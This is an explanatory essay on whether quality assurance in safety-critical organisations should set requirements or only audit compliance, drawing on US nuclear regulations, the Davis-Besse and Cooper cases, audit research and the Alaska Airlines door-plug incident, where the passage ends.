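# Should quality assurance set requirements or only audit compliance in safety-critical organisations?

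## What a quality function can be given authority to do

Organisations that build or run reactors, aircraft, drug factories and spacecraft usually have a group, most often called quality assurance, that inspects parts, reviews records, audits suppliers and reports its findings to senior managers. Its other powers vary by industry and company. Some quality groups can stop work, some can refuse a shipment, and some help set the rules they check against. Whether they should help set the rules depends largely on what happens when a rule is wrong.

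Suppose the drawing for a steam pipe allows gas pores of up to three millimetres in a weld. An inspector X-rays the weld, finds a two-millimetre pore and records a pass. A year later the pipe cracks at that pore, because at its working pressure any pore above one millimetre was dangerous. The welder met the limit, the inspector measured correctly, and an auditor would find the file in order. The limit on the drawing was wrong, and it is not obvious whether noticing this was the job of the engineer who chose it, a colleague who checked the calculation, the inspector, the quality manager, or the regulator who accepted the code it came from.

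### Two ways for work to be unsafe

A requirement is a written statement of what the work or product must satisfy, for instance that the weld hold its pressure for the life of the plant. An acceptance criterion is the measurable limit used to decide whether the work meets the requirement, here three millimetres. Quality control (QC) means inspecting or testing the product itself against set requirements. It is part of quality assurance (QA), which covers all the planned activities that give justified confidence that work meets its requirements, such as training welders, controlling drawings and choosing suppliers. QA can also mean the group that carries out these activities. An audit is a check of whether inspectors, managers and suppliers followed the required system; the auditor does not normally measure the weld again. A waiver is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement.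 Release is the decision to let a product go into use, and whoever can make that decision, or hold the product back, has release authority.

Official definitions of quality assurance differ in a way that matters for the weld. *Quality Assurance and Quality Control in Nuclear Facilities and Activities* (2020), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, lists three of them. In the IAEA's own glossary, and in the ISO 9000 vocabulary that companies of all kinds use, quality assurance provides confidence that requirements will be fulfilled. In NQA-1, the nuclear quality standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), it provides confidence that a component "will perform satisfactorily in service". The IAEA treats the three as sharing one idea, confidence that the work will achieve its requirements. But the cracked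 pipe fulfilled its requirement and did not perform satisfactorily in service, so its quality manager would have done the job under the ISO definition but not under the ASME one.

This reflects a distinction between two kinds of fault. A nonconformity is work that breaks an existing requirement, such as a weld with a four-millimetre pore. An inadequate requirement is missing, too weak or wrong, so people can meet every requirement and still make something unsafe. A welder can grind out and redo a nonconforming weld, but to fix an inadequate requirement, engineers have to change the drawing and re-examine every weld that passed under the old one.

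Real failures often combine poor workmanship with flawed design. American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, welded cargo vessels, during the Second World War, and by the IAEA's account more than 1,500 of them suffered some degree of brittle fracture. Workmanship was part of the problem. Welders had very little training, some packed joints with unfused electrodes, and the yards tracked only the feet of weld completed. Independent inspectors with gauges and non-destructive tests could catch these faults, and the yards later brought them in. But the yards had also turned a riveted British design into an all-welded one, losing the rivets that had let the joints relieve some of their stress. The welded hulls had square-cornered openings that concentrated stress, in steel that could turn brittle in the winter North Atlantic. An inspector checking the hull against the design would have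 found nothing wrong at those corners, because the design called for them. Engineers had to round the openings, add straps to stop cracks, choose steel with more care and review design changes for hidden defects. The IAEA presents the case as a lesson in workmanship, but these four of the twelve remedies it lists concern design or materials.

### Six powers

An organisation can give its quality group any of six powers, and it can give each of them without the others.

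| Power | What the holder can do | In the weld case | Would it catch a limit that is too loose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write criteria | Draft the limit and the reasons for it | Propose three millimetres, or one | Yes, if the writer knows the engineering |
| Approve or reject criteria | Refuse to let a drafted limit take effect | Send three millimetres back for better evidence | Yes, if the approver can judge the evidence |
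| Grant waivers | Let work proceed although it breaks a limit | Accept a four-millimetre pore in this pipe | No; the power only loosens limits |
| Inspect | Measure the product against the limit | Find a two-millimetre pore and record a pass | No |
| Release or hold | Let the product into use or keep it back | Keep the pipe out of service | Only if the holder may act on a safety concern as well as on a breach |
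| Audit | Check whether people followed the system, and report | Confirm that a qualified inspector used a calibrated gauge | Only if the audit covers how engineers chose the limit |

At one end of the range, an audit-only function checks and reports compliance but does not write, approve or waive requirements. At the other end, a group with all six powers decides what is acceptable, determines whether the product is acceptable, and releases it. Many arrangements fall in between. For example, a drug manufacturer's quality unit approves or rejects specifications that other departments may have drafted.

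People who want quality assurance to "set" requirements can mean that it should write them, approve them or own them. Writing a limit takes the knowledge to work it out from the stresses, the steel and the accuracy of the X-ray. Approving one takes less knowledge, but the approver has to recognise a weak argument and be free to withhold a signature. Owning a requirement means answering for it over its whole life, which includes keeping the reasons on file, revising the number when similar pipes crack elsewhere, and deciding who may depart from it. In nuclear plants, engineers commonly have this last role. The IAEA describes a "design authority", the part of the organisation responsible for keeping the plant in line with its design codes, standards and safety case. When a part falls outside its specification, the design authority may accept it "on concession" (under a waiver), with or without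 restrictions on its use. The design authority therefore has both ownership and the power to waive, and the quality department has neither.

### Criterion I of Appendix B

The American nuclear regulations show how one regulator divided these powers. Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 contains eighteen quality assurance criteria for nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants. The Atomic Energy Commission added it in 1970 after incidents and near-misses had exposed the need for formal programmes, according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The drafters drew on the quality programmes that the Department of Defense and NASA already required of their contractors.

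Criterion I deals with organisation. Under it, the company that applies for a licence is responsible for the whole quality programme. It may hand the work to contractors, but the responsibility stays with it, and the first item that NRC reviewers look for in their *Checklist for Evaluating Acceptance of Quality Assurance Elements* is that the applicant keeps and exercises that responsibility. The company must also put in writing the authority and duties of everyone whose activities affect safety. Here the drafters separated attaining quality from assuring it. Attaining quality means designing, welding, buying and operating properly, and it is the job of the line organisation, the managers and staff who design, build, operate or ship the product. (When the NRC studied failed construction projects, it put the root cause of the major quality problems in the management of some utilities, as it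 explains in *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*.)

Under Criterion I, quality assurance has two functions, neither of which involves choosing a limit. Quality staff must assure that the company has an appropriate quality programme and carries it out effectively. They must also verify, for example by checking, auditing and inspecting, that people have correctly performed the activities that affect safety.

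The criterion does give quality staff more than a right to report. They must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify quality problems, to "initiate, recommend, or provide solutions", and to verify that others have put the solutions into effect. A quality engineer who suspects that three millimetres is too loose can therefore argue for a smaller figure and check whether the designers acted. The wording does not confine "quality problems" to nonconformities, and Appendix B, like NQA-1, defines quality assurance by performance in service, so a limit that lets weak welds through is fairly clearly a quality problem. But the engineer has no power to make the new figure binding. "Provide" is the strongest of the three verbs, and a company could take it to mean that quality staff may draft the replacement limit themselves, though the Commission did not tell them to. The NRC uses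 almost the same language for companies that store spent reactor fuel, in a section of the online federal regulations (eCFR) headed *Quality assurance organization*.

The limits themselves come under Criterion III, on design control, which covers the acceptance criteria for inspections and tests. The company must have someone verify that a design is adequate, for example through a design review, an alternative calculation or a test programme. The verifier must be someone other than the original designer but may work for the same organisation. The organisation that made the original design must approve later changes, unless the company designates another.

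For a plant under Appendix B, responsibility in the weld case is fairly clear. The designer should have got the number right, and a second engineer should have caught the error. Quality staff were responsible for making sure that second check took place. They were also free to challenge the number, but whether they would have thought to do so depends on how much they knew about cracks in steel.

Criterion I does not mention stopping work, which companies cover in their own quality plans. The plan for Fermi 3, a reactor proposed for a site in Michigan, gives quality and inspection staff the authority and responsibility to stop work that departs from approved procedures or may jeopardise safety. Including safety matters because inspectors who could stop work only for a breach of procedure would have had to let the steam pipe through even if they doubted the limit.

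### Independence

A quality function is independent when the people whose work it checks do not control its reporting line, budget or careers. The first draft of Appendix B, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR Part 50* (1969), required whoever verified an activity to be independent of whoever was directly responsible for performing it. That rule would stop welders from passing their own welds, but a construction manager with a schedule to keep could still have both the welder and the inspector on staff.

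The NRC's current rule requires quality staff to report to a level of management that gives them the authority and freedom they need, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Whoever is responsible for quality at a given site must have direct access to the managers concerned. Beyond that, the NRC lets companies organise the function as they like.

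The IAEA describes several ways to organise quality assurance (QA) and quality control (QC). A company can put both in one unit that reports to senior management. It can also give each its own unit reporting to senior management, so that QA staff can judge the inspectors more objectively, or separate only QA and leave inspection in the line organisation. Small organisations may have to divide the tasks among their managers and bring in outside auditors. For products that matter less to safety, the IAEA considers it enough that nobody assesses their own work.

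A quality group finds it harder to stay independent as it gains power over requirements, because it ends up checking work or rules it helped to produce. If it wrote the three-millimetre limit and the pipe cracks, it has a motive to look for a bad weld before it questions the limit. Reporting to senior management does not remove this conflict, because the group is still judging its own rule even if it is entirely independent of the construction manager. The IAEA advises that auditors should have no part or stake in the work they assess.

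That advice is difficult to follow exactly. The combined quality units that the IAEA describes normally develop and maintain the organisation's quality programme, and then inspect and assess other people's work under it. Quality staff therefore already write procedural requirements, such as how to keep a record, when to calibrate a gauge and who has to sign. The dispute is still open for technical limits, such as the allowable size of a pore, because an error in them can hurt people directly and usually the designers have the knowledge needed to spot it.

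### Requirements from outside the company

No company writes all of its own requirements. Governments pass laws, regulators issue binding regulations and non-binding guides, and standards bodies such as ASME publish codes that become binding when a regulator or a contract makes them so. Buyers then pass the requirements on to their suppliers, and suppliers to subcontractors. According to the IAEA, some countries have only laws on the subject, while others add regulations. Where the regulations refer to quality standards, these may be mandatory or only endorsed, or the licence holder may propose one.

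In practice, nuclear plants in the United States have little choice of quality standard. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, notes in NEI (2025) that NQA-1 and its predecessors are the only quality assurance standards the NRC has endorsed for meeting Appendix B. These standards concern the control of work, and a plant could follow NQA-1 fully with a wrong number on its drawings. The company must judge the technical codes for itself. General Design Criterion 1, in Appendix A to the same Part 50, requires it to evaluate the codes and standards it uses for "applicability, adequacy, and sufficiency" and to supplement or modify them where necessary. So the pipe's owner could not defend the weld by showing that three millimetres came from a recognised code. Somebody in the company had a duty to ask whether the code suited this pipe, although the criterion does not specify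 who.

The NRC now wants to let companies write more of their own acceptance criteria. Many of the current criteria are fixed limits on temperature, pressure or dose, and the agency thinks these reflect what people knew when they wrote the rules, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). Under the rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026, a company could submit its own risk-informed or performance-based criteria instead without seeking an exemption, and the NRC would still decide whether to accept them.

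The agency would step back further from reviewing the methods and computer models used in safety analysis. A company with an NRC-approved programme for testing its models could change some of its methods without prior review, because the agency would have examined the programme instead of each model. In terms of the six powers, the NRC would replace approval of individual items with something closer to an audit.

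The same proposal would let companies use a new Appendix T instead of Appendix B for repeat builds of a design that is already in operation. The company would choose an industry standard, NQA-1 or another, and show how it closes any gaps between that standard and the rule. It would still need independent assessments of the quality programme by technically qualified people with enough authority and freedom from their management.

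Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters in July that the commission aimed to take up a final version of its July proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October the agency finalised a first major reactor rule under the same presidential order, but that rule concerned data from government demonstration reactors (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, 2026). If the July proposal is adopted as written, companies will draft more of the limits that the regulator used to supply, and each will have to decide who on its staff may reject a draft before it reaches the NRC.

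## What compliance audits find and what they miss

The narrowest possible quality function only conducts audits, and managers decide what to change in response to the findings. How much this improves safety depends on how many dangers the auditors notice and on what the managers then do.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose the owner of the cracked steam pipe had audited its welding a year before the crack. The auditor would first choose the requirements to check: a qualified inspector must X-ray every pressure weld, use a calibrated gauge and reject any pore larger than three millimetres. The auditor would then treat the three-millimetre limit as correct. Even a careful audit would not reveal that the limit was too loose unless the auditor also checked how the engineers had justified it.

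Companies in New Zealand can audit workplace safety against standards such as ISO 45001 that suit organisations of any kind. Wassenaar (2024), in the short literature review *Twice as likely to die*, warns that criteria unsuited to a company's own risks can lead to fixes that miss the real problems. The people being audited may also influence what the audit covers. In a discussion that Peter Bateman of the New Zealand magazine Safeguard opened on its forum, one contributor said every audit starts with agreeing the scope with the owner.

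Next the auditor takes a sample, because there isn't time to check everything. If the plant has 400 welds and the auditor draws 20 records at random, the sample will include a fault that affects one weld in twenty about two times in three, but a fault in one particular weld only one time in twenty. Sampling is therefore much better at finding recurring faults than isolated ones, although a single bad weld can burst a pipe.

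Records are also easier to sample than work. Bjelle and Sydnes compared Norwegian companies' safety practices with their external audits in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*. The companies relied largely on shop-floor workers' experience to manage safety and wrote little of it down. The auditors focused on formal documents and gathered evidence mainly at the higher levels of management.

Comcare's *WHS self-insurer audit report template*, from an Australian government agency, is for audits of employers that insure themselves. Auditors rate a criterion as a conformance or a non-conformance, and can add an "observation" for a one-off or minor deviation. Neither an observation nor a non-conformance covers a criterion that is met but too weak. Auditors also have to judge how much a deviation matters, and its distance from the rule can be a poor guide. A training module from RIT, an American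 university, gives the example of a fire protection pipe that nobody had painted red, which an auditor might mention as an "awareness" finding. At the power plant, an auditor would record a breach for a missing signature on a sound weld but not for a two-millimetre pore.

The auditor's influence mostly ends once the report goes to management. Findings name the problems and leave the solutions to the company, as RIT's module explains. The module recommends starting with the simple, cheap solutions. That is a sensible way to get moving, but problems that are expensive to fix can then stay on the list for years.

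An audit that follows up on safety deficiencies can miss whether the fixes worked. The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Resolution of Safety Deficiencies* (2003) was meant to determine whether staff had corrected known safety deficiencies. It examined whether they had carried out the planned actions on schedule, but did not determine whether those actions had corrected the problems.

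### A count at ten nuclear plants

Appendix B makes quality programmes compulsory at American nuclear plants, and one study of these plants recorded who discovered the problems. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Lochbaum, 1998) covers 10 of the country's 104 operating reactors and was written for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that campaigns on nuclear safety. The UCS chose one plant from each of nine combinations of reactor type and containment design, and a second from the largest class. It followed them from November 1996 to January 1998, reading about 50 reports from the owner and 25 from the NRC for each plant. It asked nine questions about every incident, including who had identified the problem, when, and what had caused it.

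The reports described more than 200 problems, and the plants' internal auditors had found none of them. NRC inspectors had found 16%, and plant workers had found 15% during testing. The rest were found in other ways, sometimes because equipment broke. Overall, 58% of the problems were found at the first opportunity, 24% at the second and 18% only after a few episodes.

Zero out of 200 is unlikely to be chance. If auditors had been responsible for 2% of such discoveries, a sample of this size would be expected to include about four, and a zero would occur less than 2% of the time, assuming that the incidents were independent. But the sample is biased against auditors. UCS also talked to plant workers, consultants, NRC staff and people living nearby, but it counted problems that owners and the NRC had reported. If an auditor spotted a worn valve before it became reportable, the discovery would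 probably not appear in the count. UCS also accepted the reports' own account of each incident, and a report may have credited a worker who followed up an auditor's question. Lochbaum believed that the auditors were finding problems, but only minor ones. The data are almost thirty years old and come from a group critical of the regulator. They support only the limited conclusion that, in 1997, internal audits at these plants contributed almost nothing to the discovery of problems serious enough to report.

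UCS attributed 44% of the problems at least partly to poor procedures, 35% to workers' mistakes, 29% to equipment failures, 22% to design errors and 9% to maintenance. The shares exceed 100% because a problem could have several causes. A poor procedure is often an inadequate requirement. Some of these procedures probably also broke a higher rule, which an auditor could have found by comparing the two documents. But between 44% and 66% of the problems involved a poor procedure or a design error, and an auditor who only compares work with procedures would have little chance of finding those.

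An incident at the Cooper plant in Nebraska closely resembles the steam pipe case. A valve did not operate properly during a test in 1997. The owners first decided they did not have to report it, because the valve's failed condition satisfied the plant's operating licence. Plant workers kept investigating and found an error in that part of the licence, dating from changes in the early 1980s. For more than a decade, anyone who audited the valve against the licence could have passed it. UCS gave the workers' response one of its five highest scores.

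### Accident reports and corrective actions

In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) searched 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what audits could have done but did not. They identified nine ways in which audits fail, in four groups. In the first group, auditors saw a threat but misjudged its importance. In the second, everyone knew about an issue, but audits did not bring timely action as it got worse. In the third, people were confused about the audit's purpose and scope. The fourth concerns focus: auditors neglected the critical hazards, paid more attention to paperwork than to operations, or missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance, which Hutchinson and colleagues call "failing silently".

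Only some of these failures concern scope. An auditor who sees corrosion and thinks it trivial has examined the right thing but misjudged it. The study also has the weaknesses of any work that starts from accidents. Investigators already know what went wrong when they write that an audit should have caught it, and an audit that prevented an accident produces no accident report. So the nine failures show how audits go wrong, but not how often.

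*Audit masquerade*, a 2024 paper by the same three researchers in the journal Safety Science, examines 327 corrective actions, the fixes that follow from audit findings. When Hutchinson discussed it on the podcast The Safety of Work, the hosts summed up the result as a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. A secondhand figure is that about 16% of the actions, or some 52, had a strong connection to the hazard in the audit question. That figure deserves some caution because TapRooT, which sells audit training, repeats it in *Do your audits identify critical safety issues?* from a LinkedIn post, without naming the paper.

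A company can close an audit finding without dealing with the hazard behind it. Suppose an auditor asks whether a plant's pressure-relief valves work and learns that nobody has tested two of them. The company could close the finding by testing the valves, which deals with the hazard, or by redesigning the test form. Redesigning the form may be worth doing, but on its own it leaves two valves that might not open.

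### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel tank that holds the fuel, according to the GAO, which conducts investigations for the US Congress. The lid was six inches thick, but corrosion had eaten through all of the carbon steel at that spot, leaving only a stainless steel lining, nominally 9.5 millimetres thick, that was not designed to carry the load. If the lining had failed, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems, according to a brochure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC task force's report, notes that the workers found the cavity by chance while repairing a cracked nozzle.

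The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid. Cracks had opened in the nozzles through which the control rods pass, and the water that leaked out left acid on the steel. The NRC team that inspected the plant found that its programme for controlling boric acid corrosion already required cleaning and inspection, but staff had not done these well enough to detect the leak. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the team thought evidence of the corrosion had existed since at least 1998 and that the company had missed several opportunities to find it.

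By the definitions used so far, most of this was nonconformity, because staff had not properly followed the plant's rule about removing acid deposits from the lid. An audit should be good at catching that, but the paperwork for the refuelling shutdown in the spring of 2000 would have reassured an auditor. Staff had recorded removing the boron from the space between the lid and its insulation and noting no acid damage to the surface. This entry matched the cleaning requirement. To discover that the lid had not been properly cleaned, the auditor would have had to look at it under the insulation, inside the containment building.

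The plant also met its licence limit of one gallon a minute for leakage from unidentified sources. In 2000, staff put the actual figure at around 0.3 gallons a minute for most of the previous operating cycle. But the limit was on how much water the plant lost, and a small leak onto bare steel could stay well below it for years while the acid corroded the metal.

FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later held its own quality group partly responsible. The NRC lists seven assessments that the company made of its management and staff after the discovery, including one dated 10 September 2002 and titled "Failure in Quality Assurance Oversight to Prevent Significant Degradation of the Reactor Vessel Head". Nobody at the plant had found the hole in the four years since 1998, whatever the quality auditors had reported. The company presentation *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* gives the root cause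 as a production focus set by management, together with "taking minimum actions to meet regulatory requirements". Managers with that attitude tend to welcome a clean audit because it shows they have done the minimum.

### Probative blindness

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". "Probative" means able to prove something. Under their definition, someone must have carried out a specific activity at a particular time, people must have intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs about safety must not have changed as a result.

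They then applied the definition to four major accidents in which, by existing accounts, prior beliefs about safety had been a significant factor. For every safety activity in the documents, they tested whether a description other than blindness fitted better, such as that nobody had done the activity. They defined blindness as a property of a particular activity, so they do not say that audits in general are blind. The same technique can be informative in one plant and blind in another, depending on who applies it and to what.

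The third condition causes some difficulty when engineers already trust a sound pipe, because a thorough test will not change their beliefs. The test is still a good one, because it would have exposed a bad pipe. The shorter definition, which compares confidence with knowledge, handles this case better. The value of a check depends on how likely it is to give a different answer when something is wrong.

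Some simple probability shows how this works, with invented numbers. Say there is a 10% chance that the limit on the weld drawing is too loose. An audit of the weld records passes 95% of the time whether or not the limit is right, because the auditor does not examine the limit. After a pass, the chance that the limit is too loose is still

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 10%.

Now let an independent engineer recalculate the stresses. This engineer also passes a sound limit 95% of the time, but passes a loose one only 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance of a loose limit is

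(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.3%.

A manager may feel equally relieved to hear "passed" in both cases, but the audit gives no reason for more confidence in the limit. It may give good reason to trust the gauge and the inspector's qualifications, because it examined those. The manager is misled when they treat the result as evidence about something the auditor didn't check.

### A hundred hazards

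In a hypothetical plant with 100 hazards, 60 are nonconformities and 40 come from inadequate requirements. Audit-only quality assurance finds 30 of the nonconformities, and managers fix 24 of those. That leaves 76 hazards, including all 40 that come from inadequate requirements.

In an organisation with N nonconformities and R inadequate requirements, audits detect a fraction d of the nonconformities and managers repair a fraction f of those detected. This leaves N(1 − d × f) + R problems. Better auditors raise d and more diligent managers raise f, but neither changes R.

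| What auditors and managers do | Nonconformities left | Inadequate requirements left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find half of the nonconformities, fix 80% of those | 36 | 40 | 76 |
| Find all the nonconformities, fix 80% | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Find all the nonconformities, fix all | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Find half of both kinds, fix 80% of those | 36 | 24 | 60 |

Even if compliance audits found every nonconformity and all of them were repaired, 40 hazards would remain. But widening the scope of audits does not always remove more hazards than improving them within their current scope. An organisation that begins at 76 hazards in the table could get down to 60 by having its auditors also look for inadequate requirements, if they were as good at finding those as nonconformities. It could also reach 60 with its current scope by raising the share of nonconformities its auditors find from half to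 five-sixths. Auditors would probably be worse at finding inadequate requirements, though. Those who know little about the cracking of steel might notice only a tenth of them, and with the same repair rate, the wider scope would then remove only about three more hazards.

The assumed repair rate may also be too high. If only 16% of the auditors' findings led to an action that dealt with the hazard, 95 of the 100 hazards would remain. The 16% comes from the *Audit masquerade* study, which measured something slightly different, so this is only an illustration. The 60 and the 40 are also made up, and the example treats every hazard as equally dangerous. Inadequate requirements may be few in an industry with long experience and mature codes, but they could easily outnumber nonconformities in a new industry, where people are still working out what can go wrong.

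### Narrow scope or weak auditors

On the evidence so far, these audits may instead have failed because the auditors were inexperienced, had too little time or were too junior for anyone to listen to them. If so, wider powers would not solve the problem, and the organisation should hire better auditors and take their reports seriously. Lochbaum similarly recommended better training or incentives for internal auditors, and blamed the industry and the NRC for putting too little emphasis on their work.

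If narrow scope were the only problem, auditors would find a fair number of the nonconformities and miss the inadequate requirements. At the ten UCS plants they found neither. Workers' mistakes contributed to 35% of the problems, and a mistake is normally a departure from some instruction, yet the auditors had identified none of those problems either. Sampling may explain part of this, since an auditor who arrives in June does not see an error that an operator makes in March, but narrow scope does not. Davis-Besse is also mainly evidence of weak auditing, because staff had not met an existing requirement to remove the acid.

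The Cooper valve case supports the other side. The licence was wrong, so a more skilled auditor checking against it would only have been more certain that the valve complied. The workers who found the error were asking whether the licence made sense.

Some evidence fits both explanations. After the discovery at Davis-Besse, the plant inspected the rest of its containment building for acid damage, and NRC inspectors reviewed this work in 2002. They found that the plant had not properly trained and certified the people doing the inspections, who had missed some corroded components, and that the inspections lacked acceptance criteria. Without criteria, even a trained inspector has to guess how much corrosion is too much, and an untrained inspector may not recognise excessive corrosion even when the criteria are clear.

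Practitioners disagree about this. When Bateman asked the forum about Hutchinson's finding that audits miss the weak signals that come before a disaster, some contributors replied that audits were never meant to pick up such signals, and one placed them "squarely in the assurance realm". Another thought the failure might be the auditor's fault, since a competent auditor looks past the paperwork. In a survey reported in Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety*, most respondents believed that audits uncover major hazards that the site did not know about. This is weak evidence that audits do so, because Risktec is a consultancy and the survey records the opinions of people who work with audits. Only about 30% agreed that a major accident following an audit would mean that the audit had failed.

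One of the forum's contributors observed that a good auditor will notice things outside the scope of the audit and pass them on as spoken suggestions or as recommendations in the report. An experienced welding engineer working as an auditor might well remark that three millimetres looks like a lot. But the remark would not be a finding, because the weld met its requirement, and managers who track only findings would have nothing to close. The organisation could change this by letting auditors record a doubt about a requirement as a formal finding, which the engineers would have to answer in writing. The auditors would still have no power over the limit.

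Wassenaar draws on both explanations and recommends remedies for each. Companies should use certified auditors with technical expertise, and keep them separate from anyone who has advised the company. Following Hutchinson and colleagues, Wassenaar also suggests that auditors compare the work described in documents with the work people actually do, and treat any difference as something to put right. Auditors who did this would catch many more nonconformities. They would also catch some inadequate requirements, because workers often depart from a procedure when it does not work, but they would still miss a limit that is too loose if everybody follows it.

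More recent research examines why organisations leave known problems uncorrected. Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2025), in *Problems in dealing with problems*, argue that scholars have explained at length how a culture produces unsafe behaviour but said much less about how it stops people from correcting problems. They build a model of "corrective culture" from existing theories of accidents, resilience and organisational learning. The model is conceptual and gives no detection or repair rates, but it suggests that the repair rate in the hundred-hazard example depends on the whole organisation, and that better auditors alone will not raise it much.

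Later events at Davis-Besse also support the weak-auditing explanation. The NRC (2004) reported that the plant's quality group had by then generally identified problems in how the company was correcting its faults, so the auditors could find serious matters once the plant was paying attention. The line organisation was slower to improve. In the same period, the NRC found that the company's evaluations of its problems were inadequate and rested on "preconceived conclusions", that the corrective actions based on them were also inadequate, and that the company had left some earlier violations uncorrected. The quality group had reported the problems, but the repairs still depended on the managers who received the reports.

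## Inspecting and releasing work in aircraft manufacturing

Aircraft manufacturers let their quality staff reject defective work. If an inspector rejects a bad weld, the job stays open until someone repairs the weld or gets permission to leave it as it is, so the inspector doesn't have to persuade a manager to fix it, as an auditor would. Regulators add a second check before each new aircraft may fly. Two failures of the Boeing 737 MAX tested this arrangement in different ways.

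### Who holds which power

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the airworthiness standards that a new type of aircraft must meet. The manufacturer designs the aircraft and proposes how to show that the design meets each standard, for example by test or calculation. Once the FAA approves the design, every aircraft that leaves the factory has to match it.

Since 2009 the FAA has delegated many of these findings through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme in which a company's own employees act for the regulator. According to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), Boeing's ODA staff may, among other tasks, carry out inspections, issue airworthiness certificates, and make engineering decisions about parts that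 do not match the approved design. Boeing must let them do this work without pressure from other parts of the company, but it remains their employer.

Under 14 CFR 21.137, the manufacturer also needs a quality system that ensures each product "conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation". The safe operation requirement goes beyond compliance, but the detailed clauses mostly do not. The clauses on suppliers, manufacturing processes, and inspection and testing all use the approved design as the standard (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

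| Power | Usual holder in American aircraft manufacturing |
|---|---|
| Write criteria | The FAA for airworthiness standards; the manufacturer's engineers for the design |
| Approve or reject criteria | The FAA, or ODA staff where it has delegated the finding |
| Grant waivers | Engineers responsible for the design, ODA staff for some nonconforming parts, and the FAA for exemptions from its standards |
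| Inspect | The manufacturer's quality staff |
| Release or hold | The FAA or ODA staff, through the airworthiness certificate |
| Audit | The manufacturer's internal auditors and the FAA |

The regulation differs from the nuclear rules on independence. The manufacturer must name an accountable manager, who has authority over all production operations and must also confirm that the quality procedures are in place. A company can still appoint a separate head of quality, as Boeing does, but the accountable manager answers to the FAA for both output and quality.

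### A door plug without its bolts

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 left Portland, Oregon, a panel broke away from its fuselage at nearly 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that can hold an emergency exit in other cabin layouts. Four bolts stop the plug from sliding upwards off the fittings that hold it against cabin pressure. The aircraft had left the factory without these bolts, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The plug had moved upwards by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free.

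Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, had fitted the bolts in Kansas in July 2023. Its staff also found that the plug's seal was 0.01 inches out of tolerance. Spirit's engineers, who had designed the plug, decided that the difference did not affect how it worked and left it alone. In effect, the owner of the design granted a waiver, and the NTSB did not connect it with the accident.

At Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, inspection worked well at first. On 1 September Boeing staff found faults in five rivets beside the plug and opened a nonconformance record. Five days later a contract mechanic working for Spirit stamped the rivets as replaced, but Boeing's quality staff noted that someone had only painted over them. The mechanic later explained that he had confused the aircraft with another one. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, and Boeing rejected this on 11 September.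 An audit-only function could have reported the painted rivets, but Boeing's inspectors could also insist on new ones, which they eventually got.

Rejecting the rivets did not stop the aircraft from moving down the production line with the repair outstanding. Workers fitted insulation, panels and seats everywhere except beside the plug, and by 17 September the aircraft had reached the last of the ten factory positions.

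Workers had to take out the bolts and open the plug to reach the rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever workers disturbed an installation that the company had already accepted. The record would have cancelled the earlier quality approvals for the plug and listed the steps for restoring it, including those an inspector had to sign. On 17 September someone wrote in the factory's tracking tool that any removal had to be written up first. Someone opened the plug the next morning, but nobody wrote a removal record.

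The NTSB could not find out who opened the plug, so it could not establish why there was no record. The only member of the door team who had experience opening these plugs was on leave that day and the next. The team leader whom the door manager approached told investigators that he had never opened one and did not have the tools. The company's instruction on removals ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing taught unusual tasks such as this one on the job, when the chance arose. Four of the five door workers the NTSB interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors.

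Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no member of the door team was on shift. Boeing workers discussing how to refit the interior exchanged a photograph that shows the plug in place with three bolts missing and the fourth position hidden. Insulation and a wall panel then covered the plug. On 20 September a quality inspector gave the final approval for the job that had begun with the rivets. She told investigators that this meant checking that others had signed off each step of the rivet repair, and did not involve looking at the aircraft. Although she could hold up the work by withholding her stamp, her final approval was an audit of the paperwork.

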